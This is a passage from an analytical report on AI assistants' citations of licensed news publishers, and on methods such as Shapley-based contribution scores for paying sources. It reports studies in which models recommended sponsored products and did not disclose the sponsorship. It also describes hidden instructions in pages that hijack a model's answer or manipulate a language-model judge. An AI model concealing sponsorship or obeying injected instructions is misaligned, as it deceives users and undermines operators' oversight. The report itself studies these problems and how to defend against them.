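A share like 28.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often an assistant would cite the same outlets if it had no deal with them. How often rival assistants cite those outlets gives a rough idea. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models in real users' conversations between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news sites, and the paper lists the 20 news sites that each company's models cited most.

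| Share of each company's news citations | OpenAI deal | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | None known | 22.8% | Not in top 20 | 1.5% |
| Associated Press | Yes | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| *Financial Times* | Yes | 7.0% | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| Axios | Yes | 6.7% | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| BBC | None known | 0.8% | Not in top 20 | 3.2% |
| Business Insider | Yes | 0.4% | Not in top 20 | 0.9% |

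Eleven of the 20 sites on OpenAI's list belong to its partners, and together they received 39% of its models' news citations. Only two of those eleven are on Google's list and three on Perplexity's. Even if the others just missed the cut-off, all eleven together would have received at most about 12% of Google's news citations and 9% of Perplexity's.

The outlets' fame can't explain a gap that large, because it is the same for every company. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, though, since any company's most-cited outlets will tend to look less popular elsewhere. Reuters is a harder problem, because it topped OpenAI's list by a wide margin, yet Poynter (2024) had listed it as having licences with Microsoft and Meta, not OpenAI. If OpenAI's models can cite one outlet so often without a deal, they might cite the Associated Press and the *Financial Times* for the same unknown reason. Yang says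 observational data can't identify the causes.

Users didn't seem to mind which outlets the models cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the quality nor the political leaning of the outlets had a significant effect on which answer users preferred.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compares two versions of ChatGPT rather than assistants from rival companies. Researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks, some from the ordinary website and some from the programming interface that developers use. According to The Decoder, *Welt* and *Bild*, both owned by OpenAI's partner Axel Springer, accounted for about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the developers' interface. *Welt* was the top source on the website and ranked 61st through the developers' interface.

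This result is the most suggestive because the publishers and the company are the same in both versions. But the website also favoured other mainstream outlets, with public broadcasters' share at 34.6% there and 12.2% through the developers' interface. The Axel Springer outlets gained more, about sixfold compared with threefold for the broadcasters, so a general tilt towards big news brands may explain part of Axel Springer's lead but perhaps not all of it. OpenAI hasn't explained why the two versions differ.

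For its report *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four assistants and examined more than 2,500 links. *The Guardian*, an OpenAI partner, stood out, appearing in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. It also appeared in 53% of Gemini's, so OpenAI's deal can't be the whole explanation. *The Sun* appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers, although its owner, News Corp, has a large OpenAI contract.

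The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers but appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and about half of Google's AI Overviews. IPPR uses these results to argue for compulsory payment and for a publicly funded news service led by the BBC. It describes the experiment as small, and only 61 of the queries produced an AI Overview.

### Reasons that need no favouritism

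Varun Shetty, OpenAI's head of media partnerships, told a conference that before launching search, the company looked at the countries where people used ChatGPT most and sought deals there with "at least a few trusted quality publishers" (Tobitt, 2026, *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers*). A search engine that didn't factor in the contracts would probably rank many of the same publishers highly.

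OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that Microsoft's Copilot gave publishers with deals from OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity 61% to 85% more citations per page than publishers without licensing deals. They attribute this lead to the publishers' size, because it appears whichever AI company signed the deal.

Models may also favor familiar names. Khan et al. (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust*, found that language models have preferences among sources that can outweigh the content and persist even when the prompt tells the model to avoid them. Such preferences could come from training text, where reputable newspapers are often mentioned with respect. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, notes that AI tools send few readers to news sites, and that these readers are more concentrated among a small group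 of publishers than those from search engines or social media. When so few outlets share the links, one famous, licensed outlet can dominate the partners' average.

A licence can also change which pages ChatGPT can read. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page says a site must let in OpenAI's search crawler to be included in ChatGPT's summaries and snippets. A publisher that signs a deal opens its pages, so the deal can raise its citations even if ChatGPT treats all the pages it can read alike. Some publishers without deals are suing OpenAI. In November 2024, a Poynter journalist got a reply from ChatGPT that it couldn't provide excerpts from the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* because of legal proceedings.

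Resoneo, a French search consultancy, looked for a preference for partners in OpenAI's search index by examining 1,249 ChatGPT answers captured in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows*, the index returned pages from partners and non-partners with the same format, length and freshness. Another analyst, Suganthan Mohanadasan, had described the index in June as looking like "a licensed tier", but withdrew the claim after a reader in Italy sent him captures that included small Italian sites. Neither Resoneo nor Mohanadasan tested whether partners get more citations. For paid accounts using the slower thinking mode, about three quarters of the search results came from Google, so any preference for OpenAI's partners would mostly have to arise after the search.

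Language and geography matter too. Foundation, a marketing agency, counts 21 media partners of OpenAI, including ten in North America and eight in Europe. In OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data, 88.7% of citations to licensed publishers went to English-language publications. If most questions were in English, the partners started with an advantage over, say, a Polish newspaper with no deal.

The questions also seem to lean towards shopping. In the study, best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews account for 58.8% of licensed publishers' citations (46.9% in the press release), while dated news articles account for only 5.1%. OtterlyAI's customers are marketers, so this may reflect what they chose to monitor. A lead in shopping answers is weak evidence of how ChatGPT credits investigative reporting.

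OtterlyAI and PressRanger checked their ChatGPT result by comparing each licensed publisher with unlicensed ones of similar citation volume. This helps account for size, but a deal might itself change citation volume. The comparison could then match a mid-sized partner whose citations rose because of its deal with a larger rival that was cited as often without one.

The usual way to control for differences between sites is to compare pages within the same site. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier citation studies for pooling different sites without this control. Comparing pages within a site wouldn't be enough to measure the effect of a deal, though, because a deal normally covers the whole site. A study would have to follow a site over time as its deal began or ended, or compare how often different assistants cite it.

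### What flat licences can't show

Even if the deals do cause the remaining gap on ChatGPT, the gap is weak evidence of what happens when an assistant pays for each citation. Most of OpenAI's deals are, as far as outsiders know, flat licences, under which an extra link costs OpenAI nothing.

Axel Springer's contract may be a partial exception. According to The Decoder (2023), the *Financial Times* reported that the company would receive a one-time payment for its archive and regular fees for current articles, with possible extra revenue for particularly popular content. If those extra payments depend on use in ChatGPT, OpenAI has some reason to show *Welt* and *Bild* less often, yet they were prominent on the German website. This is mild evidence that OpenAI does not limit partner citations to save money, but it comes from one publisher whose exact terms are secret.

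Perplexity's schemes have come closest to paying for citations, but its partners had almost no lead in citations on its own product. A revenue pool would produce that result, since it gives Perplexity no reason to cite partners more or less overall, but so would payment having no influence at all. Tobitt reports that Perplexity has also dropped advertising, which removes the revenue behind its older scheme of paying for each cited page. Shetty said OpenAI had no plans to share its advertising revenue with publishers "at this point". The available counts therefore include no large assistant known to owe a separate fee for each extra citation.

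### The promise of priority

Early in 2024, the trade magazine Adweek reported on leaked slides in which OpenAI pitched a programme for preferred publishers. Nieman Lab quotes the slides as offering "priority placement" and "richer brand expression" in ChatGPT's conversations, along with more prominent links. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the leaked material contained "a number of mischaracterizations and outdated information". In that reply, the spokesperson did not say whether the offer of priority was one of the errors.

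When ChatGPT's search feature launched that autumn, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority in queries", which doesn't rule out giving them priority in some cases. Poynter's Alex Mahadevan tried the feature and found that only 32 of the first 100 links came from outlets without an OpenAI deal. His searches were mostly about Florida and American politics, and Poynter owns the *Tampa Bay Times*, one of the local papers missing from his results. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism urged caution about such anecdotes, but told Mahadevan he wouldn't be surprised if the search favoured partners, because the publishers had probably negotiated for prominence.

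Before that launch, partners had trouble getting any working link from ChatGPT. In June 2024, Nieman Lab found that ChatGPT made up web addresses for stories by at least ten partner publications. It had earlier found the same problem with links to Business Insider's stories. When asked about the Wirecard fraud, ChatGPT correctly said that the *Financial Times* had broken the story but linked to two sites that had repeated its reporting. When the reporter asked for the original story, ChatGPT gave an address that didn't exist. OpenAI said it hadn't yet launched the citation features promised in its contracts.

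After the launch, a deal still did not guarantee accurate credit. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked ChatGPT to identify the sources of quotes from 20 publishers, including OpenAI's partners and companies suing it. The Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that publishers risked misattribution whether or not they allowed OpenAI's crawlers to access their sites.

### When researchers name a sponsor

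Outsiders can't see whether a commercial assistant has instructions to favour partners, but they can write such instructions themselves and test how a model responds. Wu and colleagues did this in their flight experiment, in which most models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. They also tested whether the models disclosed the sponsorship when the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in about 94% of cases when it reasoned before answering. On average across all the models, 65% of answers that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship.

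Models that favoured sponsors more often did not always hide the sponsorship more often. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned one, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended sponsored flights most often but concealed the sponsorship in only 35–38% of cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers, so answers with biased citations could also be free of factual errors.

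The disclosure figures are less reliable than the recommendation figures. Maier and colleagues, who repeated the experiment mostly on open models, had three other models judge the same 1,000 replies. One judge flagged concealed sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 33%. In an early run, the judge also had access to the model's private reasoning and wrongly counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user.

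The size of the commission made little difference when Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by about 80. If citations work similarly, listing partners in the system prompt could be enough to make an assistant cite them more, even if the contract makes the operator pay for each of those citations.

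Telling models to act only in the customer's interest may not stop them from favoring sponsors. When Wu and colleagues gave this instruction, many models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

The travel blog View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that these experiments show only that models follow instructions, not that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users. That is right about the live assistants, and OpenAI's *Tests publicitaires dans ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements don't change ChatGPT's answers. The argument is less convincing about the models, which responded very differently to what was only a suggestion. The experiments also involve products rather than news sources, and a model might treat a newspaper with a contract differently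 from an airline with one.

Salvi and colleagues tested placement and persuasion separately in an experiment where people chose an e-book. When the assistant was instructed to persuade participants, 61% picked a sponsored book. When it only listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more than with an ordinary search engine. Partners might therefore benefit less from having their links listed first than from having the assistant recommend their articles in its own words. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the 61% only to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. Telling the assistant to hide its intent lowered the figure to 40.7% but also made the bias harder to notice, and fewer than 15% of those participants reported noticing any.

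## Can a source's real contribution be measured well enough to pay for it?

Google's pilot and Parallel's Index promise to pay based on how much a page added to an answer. Counting citations can't measure that, so they need a contribution score, a number that estimates it. Researchers have several ways to calculate this score, and the methods can disagree about even a very simple answer.

Suppose an assistant answers a question about a new flood barrier after retrieving three pages: a newspaper article (A), a local news site (B) and an engineering magazine (C). The answer makes two points. The first is the barrier's height, which A and B both state. The second is why it opened two years late, which C explains almost fully, while A only mentions the delay. The table shows each point's share of the answer's value and how well each page supports it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

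| Point | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Reason for the delay | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

If a point is worth its weight times the best support any page gives it, the three pages together are worth 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. That total still has to be divided among the pages.

### Removing one page at a time

Leave-one-out scores a source by how much worse the answer gets when only that source is removed. Without C, the best support for the reason falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so the answer loses 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Without A, the answer loses nothing, because B still gives the height and C explains the delay better than A does. It also loses nothing without B.

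So C scores 0.24 and the other two score zero, although the height makes up most of the answer's value. This is the same problem as with the two newspapers that carried the same Reuters story. The scores add up to only 0.24, so 0.68 of the value is not credited to any source.

In practice, nobody has the table in advance, so the operator would have to run the assistant again without each page and grade the new answers. In the recordings by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking retrieved 74 candidate pages per answer, which could mean 74 extra runs for one question. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by using a smaller model in place of the original or to pick out the sources worth testing, but the faster settings give less faithful scores.

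The grading can also go wrong. Patel and colleagues had a model grade two answers that both said Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two books. One answer scored 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The inputs differed only by one irrelevant page, so a removal test would have attributed the whole difference to that page, even though it contributed nothing.

### Removing pages at random

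Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once, in random combinations. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the model's input into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Include or leave out each source at random, and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same statement from what remains.
3. Repeat this with new random selections, then fit a linear model that predicts the likelihood from which sources were present.
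4. Use each source's weight in the linear model as its score.

The linear model predicts log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability *p*. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the input had 98 sentences, and 32 random selections were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. Fewer runs were enough because only two sentences mattered much and the fitting procedure pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero.

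A linear model assumes that the sources' effects add up, which isn't true of pages that repeat each other. Removing only A or only B barely changes how likely the statement about the barrier's height is, while removing both could make it much less likely. ContextCite's random selection leaves out both pages about a quarter of the time, so it can give each of them some credit, while leave-one-out gives them almost none.

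Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. It consistently matched or beat the alternatives at predicting which removals would change the output. Adding up the model's attention to each source worked almost as well for Llama but poorly for Phi-3, so attention is not a reliable substitute.

ContextCite is attractive as a basis for payment because it tests whether the pages influenced the answer. If the model took a statement from parametric memory, removing the pages should make little difference, and none of them should get credit. The test requires the probabilities the model assigns to its words, so the operator can run it on its own model but outsiders usually can't.

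However, a page can influence an answer by making it worse. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the input to take over the model's response, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This makes ContextCite useful for detecting such attacks, but a company that paid by influence alone would pay the attacker most. The company would also have to check that the page supports the answer, as the definition of faithfulness requires.

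### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, handles overlapping sources more sensibly. Imagine the pages arriving one after another, each earning whatever it adds to the pages already there. A page's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. Three pages can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
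|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.68 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A, C, B | 0.68 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B, A, C | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.32 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| **Average** | **0.34** | **0.30** | **0.28** |

A and B now share the credit for the height, since each comes before the other in half of the orders. A gets slightly more than B in total because it also includes the delay.

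The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of the whole, here 0.92.
- *Symmetry*: two sources that add the same amount to every possible group get the same score.
- *Null player*: a source that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the value is a sum of separate parts, a source's score is the sum of its scores for those parts.

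Leave-one-out satisfies the last three but not efficiency, which matters most to anyone dividing a fixed sum of money.

The exact contribution is hard to compute because the calculation needs the answer's value for every possible subset of the pages. Six pages have 64 subsets, 20 pages have more than a million, and 74 pages have about 2 × 10²². Sampling orders or subsets gives an approximation, but each sample still requires generating and grading another answer.

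### MaxShapley, step by step

Patel and colleagues' method, MaxShapley, avoids these reruns. It uses a language model to judge from the question, the finished answer and the retrieved pages.

1. The judging model splits the answer into key points. For a question about the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film, these might be that Shirley Temple played the part and that she later served as the US Chief of Protocol.
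2. It scores how well each page supports each key point. A score of 0.3 means that the page lacks key details, 0.7 that it has most of what is needed, and 1.0 that it has everything.
3. For any group of pages, the value of a key point is the best score in the group times the point's weight. The value of the group is the sum over all the points.
4. A short calculation divides each point's value among the pages, and each page's shares are added together.

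Step 3 makes the exact calculation easy. The additivity axiom lets us handle each point separately, and to divide the credit for a point we only need to sort its scores. For the reason for the delay, A scores 0.2 and C scores 0.8. Both pages cover the range from 0 to 0.2, so they get 0.1 each. Only C covers the range from 0.2 to 0.8, so it gets the full 0.6. Multiplying by the weight of 0.4 gives A 0.04 and C 0.28. For the height, which has a weight of 0.6, A and B both cover everything from 0 to 1, so they get 0.30 each. The totals are 0.34 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.28 for C, the same as in the table of six orders.

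In general, with *m* pages whose scores for a point are *v*₁ ≤ *v*₂ ≤ … ≤ *v*ₘ, and *v*₀ = 0, the page in position *r* receives

(*v*₁ − *v*₀)/*m* + (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/(*m* − 1) + … + (*v*ᵣ − *v*ᵣ₋₁)/(*m* − *r* + 1)

times the point's weight. Each term is one stretch of the scale, divided by the number of pages that cover it.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Two people marked the relevant pages among six candidates for each of 100 questions. The researchers then compared those pages with the same number of top-scoring pages from MaxShapley, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the average index was 0.88, and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the full Shapley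 calculation needed. The best sampling method needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

An average Jaccard index of 0.88 is a good result for finding the right pages, but it doesn't test how much credit each page received. A method that gave A 0.60 and B 0.04 would get the same score as one that gave them 0.34 and 0.30, as long as both pages ranked above the others. The index is also coarse. Most of these questions had two steps, and if each had exactly two relevant pages, the index for a question could only be 1, one third or 0. An average of 0.88 would then mean that MaxShapley found both pages for 82% to 88% of the questions.

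The comparison with full Shapley scores is slightly more informative about amounts, because it checks the order of all six pages. Patel and colleagues describe the agreement as strong on MuSiQUE and on a similar collection, HotPotQA, but only moderate on MS MARCO, whose pages are messier and more like real web search results. On all 2,417 MuSiQUE questions, some with up to five steps, the average Jaccard index was lower but still above 0.70.

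The average also depends on how the judging model splits the answer into key points. When the researchers skipped a step that removes repetitive key points, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.89 on 30 MuSiQUE questions and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. They gave every key point the same weight, so their results don't show whether a model can sensibly set unequal weights, such as 0.6 and 0.4.

### Support without influence

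MaxShapley's main limit as a basis for payment is that its scores don't depend on how the assistant produced the answer. If the assistant knew the barrier's height from training and ignored all three pages, A and B would still earn 0.30 each for it, because the judging model would find the height on both. MaxShapley distinguishes between sources better than a citation count does, since it grades support and splits credit between overlapping pages, but it still measures what Worledge and colleagues call corroboration.

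Removal methods do test influence, but under them A may earn nothing for a height that the assistant read there and also knew from training. Pages that the model read can therefore be underpaid, while under the other method, pages that agree with the model's memory can be overpaid. If a company pays to sustain reporting, overpaying is probably less harmful than underpaying a newspaper whose facts have become well known.

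A company could use MaxShapley on every answer and run removal tests on a small sample to see how often high-scoring pages had no detectable influence.

### Pages the assistant never retrieved

All of these calculations divide credit among the pages in the model's input. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong group. Their working paper comes largely from Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in how the industry measures contribution because it runs its own publisher marketplace.

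They built a prototype that breaks news articles into single facts and comments. It merges different wordings of the same fact and records every publisher that carried it and when. They then looked at 1,974 answers to real search queries about the war between the United States and Iran, all from one hour in June 2026.

Among the pages retrieved for each answer, 86.2% of the cited facts and comments appeared to have only one publisher. Across the full index of 1,375 publishers, only 27.2% did, and the average fact or comment had 22.4 publishers. In the flood example, C earns 0.28 largely because no other retrieved page explains the delay. If 20 outlets whose pages weren't retrieved had also explained it, C would be easy to replace, but the calculation couldn't show that.

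The wider index also shows that "Shapley value" doesn't name a single payment rule. Mobius and colleagues derive three quite different rules from it:

- Every publisher that carried a fact gets an equal share.
- The first publisher gets everything.
- The money goes mainly to publishers without which the answer would be incomplete.

Paying the first publisher means using one row of the table of six orders instead of the average. If A published first, then B, then C, they would get 0.68, 0 and 0.24.

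The choice of rule shifts a lot of money between publishers. Established outlets with large newsrooms received 41.9% of the total under equal shares and between 46% and 50% when only the first publisher was paid, depending on how the researchers handled missing publication times. One broadcaster's share rose from 0.62% to 4.70%. But paying only the first publisher left 34.6% of the publishers that had carried a cited fact with nothing, which would give them little reason to take part. When the researchers counted only the retrieved pages, established outlets received nearly the same share under all three rules.

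These results come from one heavily covered news story, where copying is probably more common than usual. Two newsrooms can also work independently and publish an hour apart, so publishing first doesn't mean an outlet did all the reporting. All the gain from the first-publisher rule went to American outlets, while established outlets elsewhere lost slightly.

Another weakness of the prototype is that it pays for the facts the model cites and relies on the model to cite the ones it used. Mobius and colleagues criticise other methods for depending on unreliable citations, but theirs would also pay for a cited fact that the model had already learned in training. They acknowledge that removal tests remain the right way to check whether a model used what it cites.

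### How publishers could manipulate the score

Once a score determines income, publishers have a reason to raise it without adding anything useful. The simplest way is to publish the same page twice. If B's owner puts a copy on another site and the assistant retrieves both, three pages share the credit for the height, and B's owner has two of them. B's owner would earn even more by copying C's explanation into B.

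| MaxShapley score | A | B's owner | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| B's owner adds an identical copy | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B's owner adds C's explanation to B instead | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Under leave-one-out scoring, neither trick earns the owner anything, but the owner can still sabotage another source. Once B explains the delay as well as C does, removing C no longer harms the answer, so C's score falls from 0.24 to zero.

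One remedy for identical copies is to merge them before scoring, which would return B's owner to 0.30. Another is to treat each publisher as one participant instead of each page. Mobius and colleagues found that counting by article gave extra credit to publishers that filed many stories with the same fact. But an owner could register the copy under another name, and a program that compares wording wouldn't detect a rewritten version of C's explanation.

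Merging facts by meaning, as the Microsoft prototype does, catches rewrites better. But under equal shares, a site that repeats C's explanation would still be listed as a publisher and take a share. Paying only the first publisher would protect C if the recorded publication times are right. In the study, only a third of the pages from established outlets had an exact time, and one specialised site rose from 95th place to 4th, apparently because its recorded times were too early. A publisher could presumably get the same result by backdating its pages.

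Rewarding publishers for being irreplaceable creates the opposite incentive. A publisher could word a common fact so strangely that the index fails to match it with other publishers' versions. Mobius and colleagues give this as one reason not to use their third rule.

Patel and colleagues also consider paying extra when several sources confirm a point, since independent confirmation is useful. This bonus makes copying more profitable. Suppose each additional source adds half as much value as the first. A and B would then earn 0.45 each for the height. If B's owner added an identical copy of B, the owner would earn 0.80 and A would earn 0.40, and the operator would pay more in total for no new information. Patel and colleagues therefore recommend merging copies first or capping the bonus.

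Publishers can also change their writing to attract citations. The planting probe showed that a few copied words can attract one, and Selvam and Ghosh found that headings and lists can too. Marketers call the wider practice of designing pages for AI answers generative engine optimisation. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) study a hostile form of it in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, which Patel and colleagues cite as evidence that citations are easy to manipulate. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers that keep revising their pages to gain more attribution.

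These tricks earn less when payment depends on contribution, but MaxShapley's judge is also a language model that reads the publisher's text. A page could restate the likely key points in the form the judge scores highly, or contain hidden instructions to give it a high score. Patel and colleagues leave resistance to manipulation for future research. ContextCite could help find hidden instructions that affect the answer, but it wouldn't detect those that affect only the judge unless the company tested the judge as well.

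*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes rewarding useful changes as well as punishing suspicious ones. A model compares the original page with the rewritten one and counts the facts, figures and named sources that the original supports and the rewrite makes easier to find. Unsupported phrases such as "industry-leading" receive no reward and count as signs of manipulation. The assistant then moves pages up or down its list according to a score that combines the rewards and penalties. The paper argues that penalties alone can suppress manipulation but give publishers no profitable way to improve their pages.

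That seems a sensible way to treat clearer writing, which also helps readers. But it requires an earlier version for comparison, so it is harder to apply to a page written for AI assistants from the start. It also checks a rewrite against the publisher's own original, so it would miss a false figure that was already there.

### What Parallel has disclosed

Parallel's method has to handle all these difficulties at commercial scale, but its launch announcement gives no formula, error rate or test results for its estimates. Site owners can see which queries their pages help answer, how often agents refer to those pages and how unusual their contribution is.

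Agrawal, the chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Parallel’s Parag Agrawal* that Parallel can simulate an agent's work without a particular page or website and see whether the result gets worse. It can then consider what it would cost to restore the quality, for instance with more computing. If one cent of computing makes up for the missing source, the source is worth about a cent. The Shapley value extends this reasoning to combinations of sources.

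Such a simulation could partly answer the objection from Mobius and colleagues. If Parallel removes a newspaper from the whole index and lets the agent search again, the agent may find the same fact on a page that wasn't among the original ones. Deleting a page from the model's input can't reveal such substitutes because the agent doesn't search again.

Agrawal says the full calculation is far too expensive for routine use, since working out that a publisher should get one dollar might cost several. Parallel instead runs simulations to collect examples and trains models on them to predict the Shapley values. Agrawal says he is confident in the estimates but gives no figures for their accuracy, and no technical paper on the estimator appears to be public.

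A single average error wouldn't show whether the estimates are accurate enough to base payments on. When Mobius and colleagues approximated Shapley values by sampling 200 orders per query, the total share of established outlets was within about 0.01 percentage points of the exact figure, but the division among individual publishers was off by 0.56 points. The total was more accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Parallel would need to show the error for individual publishers, particularly small ones with few uses to average over.

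Other proposals base payment on something easier to verify than contribution. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro, 2026) proposes logging every time an AI system fetches a creator's work and sharing revenue in proportion to the data served, weighted by the type of request. Creators could check their share against the log. But the log wouldn't record whether the model used the text, and longer pages would earn more. If a creator supplied 2 of the 100 megabytes served in a month, its share of a $1,000 pool would be $20. It could raise that to about $39 by doubling the length of its pages with padding that adds no information.

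## Can a model be trained to cite what it used?

If models reliably cited the pages they used, citation counts would be a much better basis for payment. Training can change how a model cites, but rewarding it for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Rewarding the citations themselves works better, although most of the measured gains are in how often the cited page supports the sentence.

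### Rewarding correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are open research models trained with reinforcement learning to search, read and answer. Their developers started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer. R-Search's developers also rewarded steps in its search. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting probe on all three agents and on the shared base model. The table shows how much more often planted words changed each agent's citations than the base model's, in percentage points.

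| Question set | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

Eleven of the twelve differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, whose rate of 5.9% was about twice the base model's. That result is tentative, because no agent differed significantly from the base model when the researchers planted the words in passages from other questions, or when they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer.

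The samples were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, where the base rate is 14%, training could therefore have prevented a third of the moved citations without the study detecting it. On RAGTruth, the base rate was too low for a 7-point improvement, but the sample was larger, and the margins of error make an improvement of even 1 point unlikely for any of the agents.

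Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' searching and supplied five fixed passages so that every model had the same evidence. This separates citing from searching, but the agents normally choose their own pages and might cite those differently. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would usually have searched again. Khan and Bhuyan also didn't test a model fine-tuned (trained further) on the same data without reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning itself made R-Search worse.

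It makes sense that the agents didn't improve, because their rewards never depended on the citations. An agent that answered correctly but cited the wrong passage earned the full reward.

Training a model on correctness alone may even make its citations worse. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a larger search agent, with 30 billion parameters, this way. A typical test question depended on roughly 10 facts. The pages the agent cited supported 6.2 of them before the training and 5.3 afterwards.

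### Removing the cited text

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a citation according to how much the model needs the cited text. The model calculates how likely it would be to write the same sentence from different inputs. One part of the reward measures how far this probability falls without the cited text. The other measures how well it holds up when the model has only the cited text. When the two are added, the probability with the full input cancels out:

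reward = log *p*(sentence, given only the cited text) − log *p*(sentence, given everything else)

Suppose the model has an 8% probability of writing a sentence given only the cited text, and a 1% probability given only the rest of the input. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 8, or about 2.1. If the model had learned the fact in training and the probability were 8% in both cases, the reward would be zero.

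For each sentence in an answer, the model generates ten sets of citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is then trained to favor the answer with the improved citations over the original. Chuang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. On a benchmark of long documents, its citation F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9. It reached 79.1 when the trained model also chose among ten sets of citations for each sentence. The answers were about as accurate as before.

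The reward tests whether the cited text influenced the answer, but in the benchmark, GPT-4o judged only whether the text supported each statement. The higher scores therefore show that the citations support the statements better. They don't show whether causal faithfulness also improved, though it may have.

The reward also favors citing duplicate sources. If the model has two copies of the same Reuters story and cites only one, the other copy remains in "everything else", so the reward is close to zero. Citing both earns a high reward. A model trained this way could learn to cite every copy, and an operator charged per citation would pay for each one.

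Zhou and colleagues train causal faithfulness more directly. Their method, CREDIT, uses the same kind of removal test as their study of commercial models:

1. The model answers a question with some outside information in its input, and ends with a line naming what it relied on.
2. It answers four more times without that information.
3. If the first answer depended on the information, a program rewrites the last line to credit it. If the model would have given that answer anyway, the line becomes "none".
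4. The model is fine-tuned on its own responses with the corrected lines.

Zhou and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits information that mattered and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. For user suggestions, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. For passages that argued for a wrong answer to a science question, it raised the same model's score from 66% to between 77% and 84%, depending on the training run. After training, the model mostly stopped crediting passages that hadn't mattered.

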